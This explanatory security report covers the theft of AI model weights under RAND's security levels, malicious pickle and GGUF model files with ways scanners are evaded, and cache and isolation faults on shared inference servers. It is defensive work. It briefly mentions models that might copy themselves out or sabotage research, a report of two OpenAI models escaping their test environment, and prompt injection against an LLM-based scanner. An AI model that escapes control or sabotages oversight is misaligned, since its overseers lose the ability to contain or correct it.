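A company that develops a leading model can follow the same steps until it has to rank the threats. Ranking them by multiplying likelihood by loss is hard, because the chance of theft is unknown and the loss may fall on people outside the company.

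*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the most widely used threat model for the theft of model weights. It covers only the confidentiality of weights, leaving out tampering, availability, misuse of the public service, and models whose developers publish their weights. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the report, explained the focus on weights to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. A thief avoids the training cost and the developer's monitoring, and can remove the model's trained refusals with a little more training. In early 2024, RAND counted one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

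The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Five of the categories would be familiar to any security team:

- running unauthorised code, often through flaws the vendor has not yet discovered (zero-days)
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the access-control system
- going round that system, for instance by finding a forgotten and less protected copy of the weights
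- compromising a supplier.

The other four are AI-specific attacks, such as copying a model through its public interface; eavesdropping, side channels and routes into disconnected networks; physical intrusion, up to military seizure; and the recruitment, bribery or extortion of staff. Most of the 38 have documented uses against real systems. To show how accessible some of them are, RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

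RAND's main conclusion from the list is that strength against one category does not make up for weakness in another. A developer with excellent software security can still have its model stolen from an unguarded backup.

The researchers divided attackers into five tiers and defined a security level for each, meaning the protection needed against that tier. They had experts score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector was for each tier, rather than multiplying chances by losses. The experts judged eight vectors probably infeasible for the lower three tiers but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals can overlook them.

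| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that let staff use weights but not easily copy them, two independent layers of security |
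| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output, computing inside a TEE, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The scores average the experts' opinions, and the experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. Opinions on what SL4 and SL5 require ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that nothing could seriously hinder a top state. Counting known incidents would not resolve the disagreement, since many of the national-security experts said that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public. The levels are therefore best used to make a developer's assumption explicit ("we are defending against criminals, not states"). They are much less reliable for predicting whether a particular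 set of measures will work.

### Why limiting outbound traffic helps

Model weights are unusually large for secrets, so the time needed to steal them depends heavily on bandwidth. Copying out one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, and about 93 days at one megabit (10⁶ bits) a second. A two-hour theft can be over before anyone has read the alert. If the theft takes three months, defenders have many chances to notice it, and the developer may have a better model by the time it finishes.

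Such a limit is attractive because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used. A limit in hardware still holds after an attacker has taken over every server behind it.

However, replies to customers have to leave by the same route. One megabit a second carries 125,000 bytes each second, or roughly 30,000 tokens of plain text at four bytes each. That is enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second, far too few for a popular service. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, say that inference providers' normal traffic is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. If replies totaled 1,000 gigabytes a day, an attacker who controlled the server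 and could use all of that traffic to carry hidden data would need about a day to steal a one-terabyte model.

They propose checking the replies as well as counting them. A separate, trusted server repeats the model's calculation with the same random seed and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have produced. The attacker must then either risk detection or hide much less data in each reply. In tests on an open model with 30 billion weights, the researchers estimated that the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable to the attacker, so an attack that took one day would take more than 200. This result depends on the second server not being compromised. *Haiku to Opus* suggests instead having the most capable model only answer short questions from a weaker one, which writes the text that customers see.

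RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin the service for legitimate users. Both could be right about different systems, since a tight limit that is unworkable for a public chatbot or video generator can suit a research cluster that produces a few reports a day.

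Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found in tests on small open models that compression could cut the time for a theft from months to days. A developer should therefore treat the 93 days above as an upper figure and set its network limit with a wide margin. A network limit also does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, or a competitor from imitating the model by collecting its replies.

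Insiders are the hardest of these problems. Nevo asked Rodriguez and Harris to imagine a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of 50 employees with full access to the weights. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. With ten employees, the chance that all are trustworthy is 82%. The calculation treats the employees as independent and the 98% is only an example, but it explains why some of RAND's experts wanted to limit full access to the low tens of people. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. SL3's copy-resistant interfaces are a compromise that lets many people work with a model that very few can copy.

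A model's size does not protect the ideas behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's levels to training techniques and design knowledge, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The paper identifies 44 attack vectors and recommends compartmentalisation, in which few people know the whole method, as the main defence.

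### What has happened to SL5 since 2024

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national-security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a national effort to reach it. The most detailed attempt so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the project as a collaboration among AI developers, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and security specialists. It aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that they could activate it within six months of deciding to.

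*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March, describes an adversary equivalent to 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. In the proposed design, the whole development network has no connection to the outside world. Its "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and run only software that has been tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware caps the traffic leaving each enclave, and anything larger travels on encrypted physical media. Two authorised people must be present in the protected areas at all times.

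The cap works only if the models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state openly. They suggest ways to keep it true, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before a reply leaves the enclave. They also largely avoid the conflict with customers by designing for a company that uses its best model internally to automate its own research, rather than serving it to the public. This is a reasonable choice for the models they have in mind, but it means the draft doesn't show how to protect a public assistant at SL5.

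They also acknowledge several unsolved problems. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and nobody can reliably detect hostile content in external training data. Training one model across several sites may not be feasible if large transfers have to go by courier. Current chips also don't provide enough protection. The memory isolation of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the adjacent CPU, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

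The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures specific to that threat for a later version. That omission may not last long. Sebastian Mallaby opened the CFR podcast episode *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* with OpenAI's admission that two of its models had escaped their testing environment.

Other work has begun to apply the levels to assets that RAND left out. *AI Integrity* (2026) defines versions of SL4 and SL5 for preventing backdoors and recommends that NIST develop voluntary standards from them. Limiting outbound traffic would do little to stop an attacker from planting a backdoor, because that requires getting a small change into the system rather than moving a terabyte of data out.

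### Are developers on track?

In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and then ran Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. He thought the leading companies needed SL5 because top states would make them priority targets, and he suspected that some thefts had already happened. His main argument was that a company paying for SL5, which he guessed might take a third of its budget, would fall behind competitors that did not. He thought the problem was solvable, but probably only with government involvement.

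His estimate is old and was an outsider's guess. More recent public evidence is limited. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists weight security among the common elements of twelve developers' policies, but those policies are commitments and don't show what security is in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower security levels. Neither source is based on an inspection of developers' systems. It is easier to establish that developers fall short of the top level, SL5, because the task force itself does not expect SL5 before 2028.

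Security specialists disagree about how much this matters. In June 2025, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, and Chris Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, discussed weight theft on a podcast from CSIS, a Washington research centre. The episode, *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, also covered the debate over "AI security doomerism", a dismissive name for pessimism about whether AI can be secured, and how governments could strengthen companies' incentives.

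One reason for doubt is that stolen weights lose their value quickly. Developers replace their models within months, and if Chinese companies are catching up anyway, theft gains them less. *Security* (2025), a talk by a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, addressed this question. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the answer depends on the purpose of the theft. A newer model elsewhere reduces the competitive value of a stolen one, though he thought a thief might still gain years, but the newer model makes no difference to someone who wants the old one's help with a weapon.

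The title of Mallaby's episode makes the related claim that computing power, not models, decides the race between countries. At the price Nevo cited, a thief could generate a billion tokens for about $5,000, but a country generating a trillion tokens a day would pay about $5 million a day and need enough chips. Scarce computing power therefore limits how much a state can gain from using a stolen model across its economy, but it barely limits a small group with one harmful project.

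Doubts about whether better security would help are harder to answer. In an interview reprinted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Rob Wiblin raised one with Holden Karnofsky, though he said he did not believe it himself. Even an enormous effort might only raise the cost of theft to a billion dollars, which a large state would happily pay, and it might give false comfort. Karnofsky replied that security is not all or nothing, because difficult operations sometimes fail, a delay of months can matter a great deal, and stealing a model without being caught is harder than just stealing it.

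Karnofsky's reply seems right for the steps up to SL4, which would stop many attackers even if the strongest still got through. It is a weaker argument for SL5, which interferes most with a developer's daily work and is aimed at the few attackers most likely to succeed anyway. The case for SL5 therefore depends on how much harm those attackers could do with a particular model.

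## How can a model file attack the machine that loads it?

Most organisations that use AI download model weights made by someone else and open them on their own machines, which can expose those machines to attack. Some model files contain instructions that the loading program carries out. Others come with code or settings that make the program run something it shouldn't. A malformed file can also exploit a bug in the program that reads it.

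### Pickle files contain instructions

Python, the language of most machine-learning software, includes a module called pickle for saving objects to a file. An object, such as a model with its layers, bundles data with the functions that work on it. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python follows to rebuild the object. The interpreter keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where items are added to and taken from the top.

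Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, give a harmless example: a model with one tensor (an array of numbers) whose values are in a separate file. The tensor's code specifies how to restore it, by calling a particular function with a particular filename. When the developer saves the model, pickle writes the name of that function and the filename into the file. Loading then goes roughly like this:

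1. The first instructions name the model's class, which is the template for such objects. The interpreter imports the class and creates an empty model.
2. The next instruction names the function that reads weights. The interpreter imports the function and puts it on the stack.
3. The filename goes on top of it.
4. An instruction called REDUCE takes both off the stack, calls the function with the filename, and puts the resulting tensor back.
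5. An instruction called BUILD attaches the tensor to the empty model, and STOP returns the finished model to the program.

In step 4, the interpreter doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with models. The function's name is text in the file, so an attacker can replace it with the name of Python's function for running operating-system commands, and put a command where the filename was. REDUCE then runs the command with all the permissions of the person loading the model.

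The attack runs during loading, so the victim doesn't have to use the model at all. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows a file that begins with an instruction to delete everything on the machine, followed by the instructions for the original model. If the command were less conspicuous, the rest of the file could rebuild a working model and the user might notice nothing.

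People have warned publicly about pickle since at least 2011. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning frameworks, still adopted it in 2018 because it is compact and can save complex objects without extra work. Researchers have since found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Some stole credentials, and others opened a connection through which the attacker could run commands.

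Pickle is still common, though less so among new models. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%) that met a similar popularity threshold and were created between July 2025 and June 2026. However, old models stay in use for years, and developers who convert a model to a safer format often leave the pickle version beside it.

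### A format that holds only numbers

Hugging Face released the main alternative, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is plain structured text listing each tensor's name and number type, among other details, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so editing the file can change the weights but can't add a command. (An attacker could still plant a backdoor by changing the weights, which is a separate problem.)

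The drawback of safetensors is that it stores only numbers, so the loading program has to get the model's architecture from somewhere else. Casey and colleagues found that adoption was growing, partly because Hugging Face offers a tool that converts a model and proposes the new file to the model's owner. But most owners ignored those proposals, and many developers reported problems such as errors when loading converted models.

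### Why scanners miss malicious files

Hugging Face and other sites scan pickle files for dangerous content. The simplest scanners have a deny list of functions that a model file should never call, such as the one that runs operating-system commands. They read the file's instructions without executing them and flag the file if a listed name appears.

One weakness is that the list is never complete. Many ordinary Python functions pass their input to a dangerous one without checking it. Liu and colleagues searched Python's built-in modules and common libraries and found 133 functions that an attacker could use in this way. The best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of them.

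A scanner can also fail because it reads the file differently from the program that loads it. Frameworks accept models in many kinds of archive and compressed file, and a scanner that doesn't unpack one of them can't check the pickle inside. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which five frameworks end up loading pickle data, and every scanner they tested missed 19 of them. They also made files that caused an error in the scanner, stopping it before it gave a result. Seven of their nine variants got past all the scanners.

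Qin and colleagues found another mismatch. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a short number, which Python looks up in a table. The researchers built two test files that alter the table before using the number. A scanner that reads the number without tracking the change can't determine which function Python will fetch. ModelScan, a widely used scanner, passed both files as safe. PickleScan flagged them only because they imported an unfamiliar module, and it did not identify the dangerous function.

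Their own scanner, DITTO, avoids the first kind of mismatch by using the framework's normal loading code to find the pickle instructions. It then works through the instructions itself, recording the sensitive steps instead of executing them. Finally, it gives the relevant part of the record to a language model, which judges whether the steps look like rebuilding a model or an attack.

This last stage is needed because a function's name often doesn't show whether a file is malicious. Python's *getattr*, which fetches a named part of an object, appears both in attacks and in ordinary image-recognition models. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in the new, popular repositories "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected them all and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used *getattr*.

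In tests on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO missed no malicious model in any of three runs and raised an average of seven false alarms per run, or 0.7%. On the same collection, PickleScan missed none of the malicious models it managed to scan, but raised false alarms on 28.7% of the harmless ones. If one model in 1,000 were malicious, DITTO would raise about seven false alarms for each real attack, while PickleScan would raise about 287, more than most people would keep investigating.

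The result depends heavily on the language model that gives the verdict. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, missed 24 of the 92, mostly demonstrations that ran a harmless command, while a small Google model made no mistakes. In seven of the 20 false alarms across the three runs, the default model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. An attacker can also try prompt injection by writing text into the file. DITTO passed the researchers' preliminary test of this, but they concede that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

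### Listing what loading may do

With an allow list, the loader instead blocks every function that is not on the list. PyTorch's "weights-only" loader works this way and has been the default since version 2.6. Its list is fixed, however, and some legitimate models need other functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader would block. Some libraries switch off the weights-only loader so that their own models will load, leaving users to rely on scanners.

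PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each library. It relies on a library's models having a predictable structure. It starts from the source code of the model's class and finds every type of object that the model can contain, then every type that those objects can contain, and so on until it finds no new types. If a type has a special function for restoring it, as the tensor above did, PickleBall adds that function to the list.

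The result is one list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For flair, a library for analysing text, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. If a file refers to something outside them, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use the placeholder. This lets a model load even if its file contains unneeded items that aren't on the lists, such as leftover training records.

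The test collection had 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. PickleBall blocked all 84, though Qin and colleagues later found that one of them was harmless. PickleBall correctly loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader. Of the 51 it refused, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Kellas and colleagues attributed these refusals mainly to inconsistent naming in the files.

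PickleBall does not prove that loading is safe. An attacker might find a harmful combination of permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. They also had to edit the source code of five of the libraries by hand before their tool could analyse them. Still, a false alarm from PickleBall only stops a harmless model from loading, whereas a scanner whose deny list misses a malicious model lets the attacker's code run.

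A less obvious weakness of allow lists is that they check names and not the code behind them. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) exploits this with a software package that replaces a standard Python component found on most allow lists. The victim installs the package because the model's instructions require it. The model file then calls the component by its permitted name and gets the attacker's version. PyTorch's loader stopped only 39 of 1,000 such models.

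In the other two ShadowPickle attacks, the file calls a function in an obscure public package or in an extra file that comes with the model. PyTorch's loader stopped all 2,000 of these, so the attacker would have to persuade the victim to switch off its protection. All three attacks require the victim to install or download something besides the model file. Someone who installs an attacker's package is already at serious risk, so ShadowPickle is useful mainly as evidence that checking the model file alone isn't enough, rather than as a new way into a machine.

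The table gives the share of malicious models that each tool missed and the share of harmless ones that it flagged or refused. The percentages from the tests by Qin and colleagues exclude files that a tool failed to scan, which for ModelScan were about a fifth of the files. Fickling is a scanner with a short allow list, and ModelTracer loads the model and monitors what it does.

| Test collection | Tool | Malicious models missed | False alarms |
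|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues: 84 malicious, 252 harmless | ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| | ModelTracer | 47.6% | 0% |
| | PyTorch's weights-only loader | 0% | 37.7% |
| | PickleBall | 0% | 20.2% |
| Qin and colleagues: 92 malicious, 959 harmless | ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| | PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% |
| | Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| | DITTO | 0% | 0.7% |
| Pradhan and colleagues: 3,000 malicious, 3,000 harmless | ModelScan | 100% | 0% |
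| | PickleScan | 100% | 0% |
| | Fickling | 0% | 94.5% |
| | PyTorch's weights-only loader | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| | ModelTracer | 10.6% | 0% |

PickleScan detected all the attacks in one collection and none in another, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacks tested. The choice of harmless models also affects the results. Kellas and colleagues chose libraries that define their own types of model, which a fixed allow list handles badly, while Pradhan and colleagues used the most popular text-generation models.

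### Code and settings beside the weights

Switching to safetensors removes the instructions from the weights file, but the program still needs code that defines the model's architecture. Libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers include code for common architectures. A model with a new design may come with its own Python files, which run on the user's machine with the user's permissions. In Transformers, users have to allow this explicitly through a setting called *trust_remote_code*.

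Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%). They also found it in 3.20% of repositories on OpenCSG, 4.65% on ModelScope, and all 42 on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab. The repositories with custom code include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1. On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025.

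Most of this code is presumably benign, but pickle scanners do little to check it. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and two similar tools on the repositories. The tools reported nothing in the code that runs during loading, because they mainly inspect saved model files. A user who turns on the setting therefore has to trust the author. Even if the author is trustworthy, an attacker who takes over the author's account can replace the code in a repository that people have used safely for years.

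Leaving the setting off has not always been enough either. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw the company found in Transformers. The library accepted settings from a model's configuration file without filtering out internal ones, such as the one that selects the code for attention, the calculation that relates tokens to one another. By changing this setting, an attacker could make the library download code and run it without isolation, even if the user had disallowed remote code.

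The victim only had to load the model in the usual way, and saw no warning. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security says only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x are affected, and only on machines that also have an add-on package called *kernels*. The narrower account seems more likely to be right, since Pluto Security identifies the release that introduced the faulty code.

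The maintainers released the repaired version on 4 March 2026, more than eleven weeks before the CVE record appeared on 24 May. Users who waited for that record before updating therefore stayed vulnerable during those weeks, when routine updates would have protected them. Programmers can prevent this type of flaw by accepting only the settings that a downloaded model legitimately needs to specify. They should also apply the same permission check to every way of loading downloaded code, so that a user who has refused remote code doesn't get it another way.

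A permission check can also fail because of its timing. If a program checks a model's files and then fetches them again to load them, an attacker who changes the files in between can make it run a version it never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The usual fix is to download the files once, then check and load that copy.

### A file that lies about its size

A format without instructions can still be dangerous if the program reading it has a bug. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, uses GGUF, a format designed for loading language models quickly. In 2025, Kellas and colleagues wrote that GGUF had no known dangerous operations. CVE-2026-7482 was a flaw in how Ollama read the file, so it doesn't contradict them.

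A GGUF file states each tensor's offset (where it starts) and size in bytes. According to the CVE record published by GCVE (2026), Ollama before version 0.17.1 accepted files whose stated offsets and sizes extended past the end of the file, and then read past the end of the memory it had set aside.

Suppose the file has 100 bytes, numbered 0 to 99. A valid file might declare a tensor with an offset of 60 and a size of 30, which occupies bytes 60 to 89. An attacker leaves the offset at 60 but declares a size of 400. The file has only 40 bytes from the offset onward, so the server reads the other 360 from whatever comes next in its memory.

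The fix is to check, before reading, that the offset is no greater than the file's length and that the size is no greater than the length minus the offset. Here the size limit is 100 − 60 = 40, so the program accepts a size of 30 and rejects 400. Checking that offset plus size is at most 100 would be unsafe, because the addition can overflow, as it did in the photo viewer. If the program stored the sum in eight bits, which can hold at most 255, an offset of 60 and a size of 200 would total 260, wrap round to 4, and pass the check. Real programs use larger integers, but an attacker can overflow those by choosing larger numbers.

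Ollama made the faulty read while converting the uploaded model to a smaller format, and the leaked memory ended up in the new model file. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* explains that an attacker could then tell the server to upload that file to a registry the attacker controlled. Ollama as distributed required no login to request either the conversion or the upload. The leaked memory could include API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations.

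Cyera, the company that discovered the flaw, reports in its advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that the attack took three requests. It counted about 300,000 Ollama servers reachable from the internet. Unlike the pickle attacks, this one didn't require anyone to download a bad model, because the attacker sent the file directly to the server.

### Which defences to apply first

The first defence is to choose safetensors over pickle, which stops attacks through instructions in the weights file and takes little effort when the model's author already provides both versions. If only a pickle file exists, a restrictive loader such as PyTorch's or PickleBall is a better safeguard than a scanner alone. The choice of format would not have stopped the attacks on Transformers or Ollama.

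Next, a team can pin versions, which means specifying the exact revision of a model repository and of each software package instead of taking the newest. If an attacker later hijacks the author's account, the pinned model does not change. Pinning does not help if the chosen revision was already malicious, or if someone alters the copy on the team's own machine. (Signatures on model files, covered in a later section, help with altered copies.) Pinning can also do harm if the team forgets to update the pin. For example, a pin to Transformers 5.2 would have kept the flaw that version 5.3.0 removed.

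Isolation limits the damage when these measures fail. The team loads an unfamiliar model in a container or virtual machine that can't read the company's other files and has no network access. Malicious code may still run there, but it can't easily send anything out or download more malware. For Ollama, blocking outgoing connections would have prevented the upload, and requiring a login would have kept strangers from making the requests.

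Finally, the loading machine should hold no credentials. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) lists cloud credentials, remote login keys and API tokens among the assets at risk from the Transformers flaw. An attacker who takes over a machine without them has much less to steal and fewer ways to reach other systems. A server that answers users has to hold their prompts in memory, where an attacker could steal them, so the team should open and convert new models on a separate machine and copy only the converted files to the server.

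## How can users of a shared model server harm or spy on one another?

Users' requests on a shared model server can affect one another even if the company loads only trusted model files, because the inference engine processes many people's prompts together and reuses work between them. Faults in this sharing can corrupt or delay a user's answer. Even when the sharing works as designed, it can reveal what someone else asked.

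### Why engines share work between users

To produce one token, a GPU must read essentially all of the model's weights from its memory. If the weights take up 16 gigabytes and the GPU reads 3,200 gigabytes a second, each token takes at least 5 milliseconds, so a lone user gets at most 200 tokens a second. When 32 people are waiting, the engine can read the weights once and compute the next token for all of them. The extra arithmetic adds little time, so each person still gets nearly 200 tokens a second. Giving each person a separate GPU would cost 32 times as much and be hardly any faster.

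The second saving comes from the KV cache. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same 2,000 tokens have the same keys and values for those tokens. With prefix sharing, the engine computes them once and reuses them for later requests. Suppose 100 employees each ask the travel assistant a 50-token question, and the application puts the same 2,000-token system prompt before each question. Prefix sharing reduces the input tokens the engine processes from 205,000 to 7,000.

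The engine divides the cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks each request may use. When memory runs short, it discards old blocks and gives their space to another user. The table has to stay correct while requests arrive, finish and get cancelled unpredictably. If the engine gives a request the wrong block, it may not crash, because the block still contains numbers of the right kind.

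Shi and colleagues demonstrated this by sabotaging vLLM. They used a known flaw to replace the function that looks up a request's blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, then each sent a greeting with their own name, and both received a reply addressed to Alice. Accidents have had similar effects. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a caching bug had shown some users other people's chat titles and histories. More recently, according to releasealert.dev, vLLM version 0.27.0 fixed a flaw that could give one user part or all of another's result.

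### Fuzzing with many requests at once

A fuzzer that alters one request at a time will rarely find such faults, since each request may be valid on its own. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer called GRIEF whose input is a trace, a timed list of what several clients do. In a short trace, one client might send a long prompt, 5 milliseconds later a second might send a prompt with the same beginning, and the first might then disconnect before getting an answer.

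GRIEF changes the timing of events in a trace, adds or removes events, and splices traces together. It can align two traces so that one fills the cache while the other is busiest. It keeps traces that cause anomalies or heavy load and alters them further. The assumed attacker is an ordinary customer who uses the documented interface and cannot pick a victim or look inside the server.

A wrong answer is harder to recognise than a symptom such as a stalled server, because a model's output can vary for harmless reasons. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious trace with the random choice of tokens switched off, and labels each prompt so that it can send the same text again. Outputs can still differ, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order when it processes a different number of requests together, which slightly changes the rounding errors. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that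 is enough to change which one ranks first.

To separate these cases, GRIEF finds the first token at which the two outputs differ and looks at the probabilities in the replay. It computes

Δ = log P(token in the replay) − log P(token in the original run).

GRIEF dismisses the difference if the original token was among the likeliest candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, for example, it would treat the difference as rounding if the replay gave its own token a probability of 41% and the original token 39%, since Δ would be about 0.05. If the probabilities were 90% and 0.1%, Δ would be about 6.8, and something other than rounding probably produced the original token. GRIEF can also read the engine's own record of its cache blocks, but it reports a suspicious pattern there only if the pattern recurs in at least two thirds of the re-runs.

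Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine, using a model with only half a billion weights to keep the tests fast. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. The engines' developers confirmed 10, and two had received CVE numbers. The paper's results table lists only 13: seven cases of corrupted state or broken isolation, four of severe slowdown, and two crashes or hangs. All 10 confirmed findings are in the table, so the missing two must be unconfirmed, but the paper doesn't explain why it omits them. The University of Maryland's *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, published in July 2026, gives a later count of 16 vulnerabilities, still with 10 confirmed, and four CVEs.

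### A wrong answer with a disputed cause

Zhao and colleagues measured the harm from one corruption fault by giving a larger model, with eight billion weights, arithmetic problems from a standard test. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times next to an ordinary request, and ten times next to a request that triggered the fault. In one problem, a mother gets 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her own mother. The model consistently gave the correct answer, 87, when the problem ran alone. Next to the trigger, it consistently answered 63 because it left out the friend's 24. The wrong reply was fluent, and the server reported no error.

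Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to stale cached data from another request. But the public record for this flaw, CVE-2026-7141, now lists it as disputed. According to GCVE (2026), a third party suggested that the answers differ only because vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, which changes the rounding. A proposed patch didn't fix the problem, according to the same record.

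Two details in the paper fit the rounding explanation. When the researchers replaced the trigger's text with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. If the victim's request had been reading the other request's cached values, different text should usually have produced a different error. Also, the right and wrong answers to the outfit problem first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other has "24 multiplied by 2", the kind of near tie that rounding could decide.

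However, the answers stayed stable alongside an ordinary request, and Zhao and colleagues report that developers reproduced and acknowledged all seven corruption findings. Old data that happened to be the same each time could also explain the identical errors. vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of how it groups requests. If the test were repeated with that setting on and the model still answered 63, rounding could not be the cause.

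Until someone reports such a test, this case is weak evidence that users can corrupt one another's cached data, and even weaker evidence that they can spy on one another. The university's article mentions private prompts appearing in other users' sessions, but the cases the paper describes in detail don't show this, and Zhao and colleagues say the fault does not behave like a direct leak of text.

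### Delays and delayed crashes

The evidence for the slowdown is much clearer. Eight simulated users sent vLLM a steady stream of requests, and the median wait for a first token was 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then repeatedly sent a valid but resource-intensive request, never more than one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other users' requests received a first token, and the median wait for those was 18.8 seconds. Zhao and colleagues report that the wait was 1,361 times the normal one, but their medians imply more than 1,500 times. Normal service returned once the ninth client stopped.

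The bottleneck was the CPU, not the GPU. The attacker's request added CPU work at every decoding step, and the operating system kept interrupting the single engine process that serves everyone. Between interruptions the GPU sat idle. Better scheduling inside the engine can't help while the engine isn't running, and limiting each customer's simultaneous requests can't help because the attacker needed only one. An operator could instead cap the options that make a request CPU-heavy, or count CPU time as well as tokens against each customer's allowance. The small test model probably exaggerates the delay, since its GPU steps are so short that any extra CPU work takes up most of the time.

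The crash affected SGLang when it served LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a shared model for one customer or task. GRIEF found it after about two minutes. The trace combined a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, requests for several adapters at once, and a burst of requests for one of them. SGLang could handle any one of these conditions, but the combination made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the adapters actually loaded. A later check detected the mismatch and ended the whole process.

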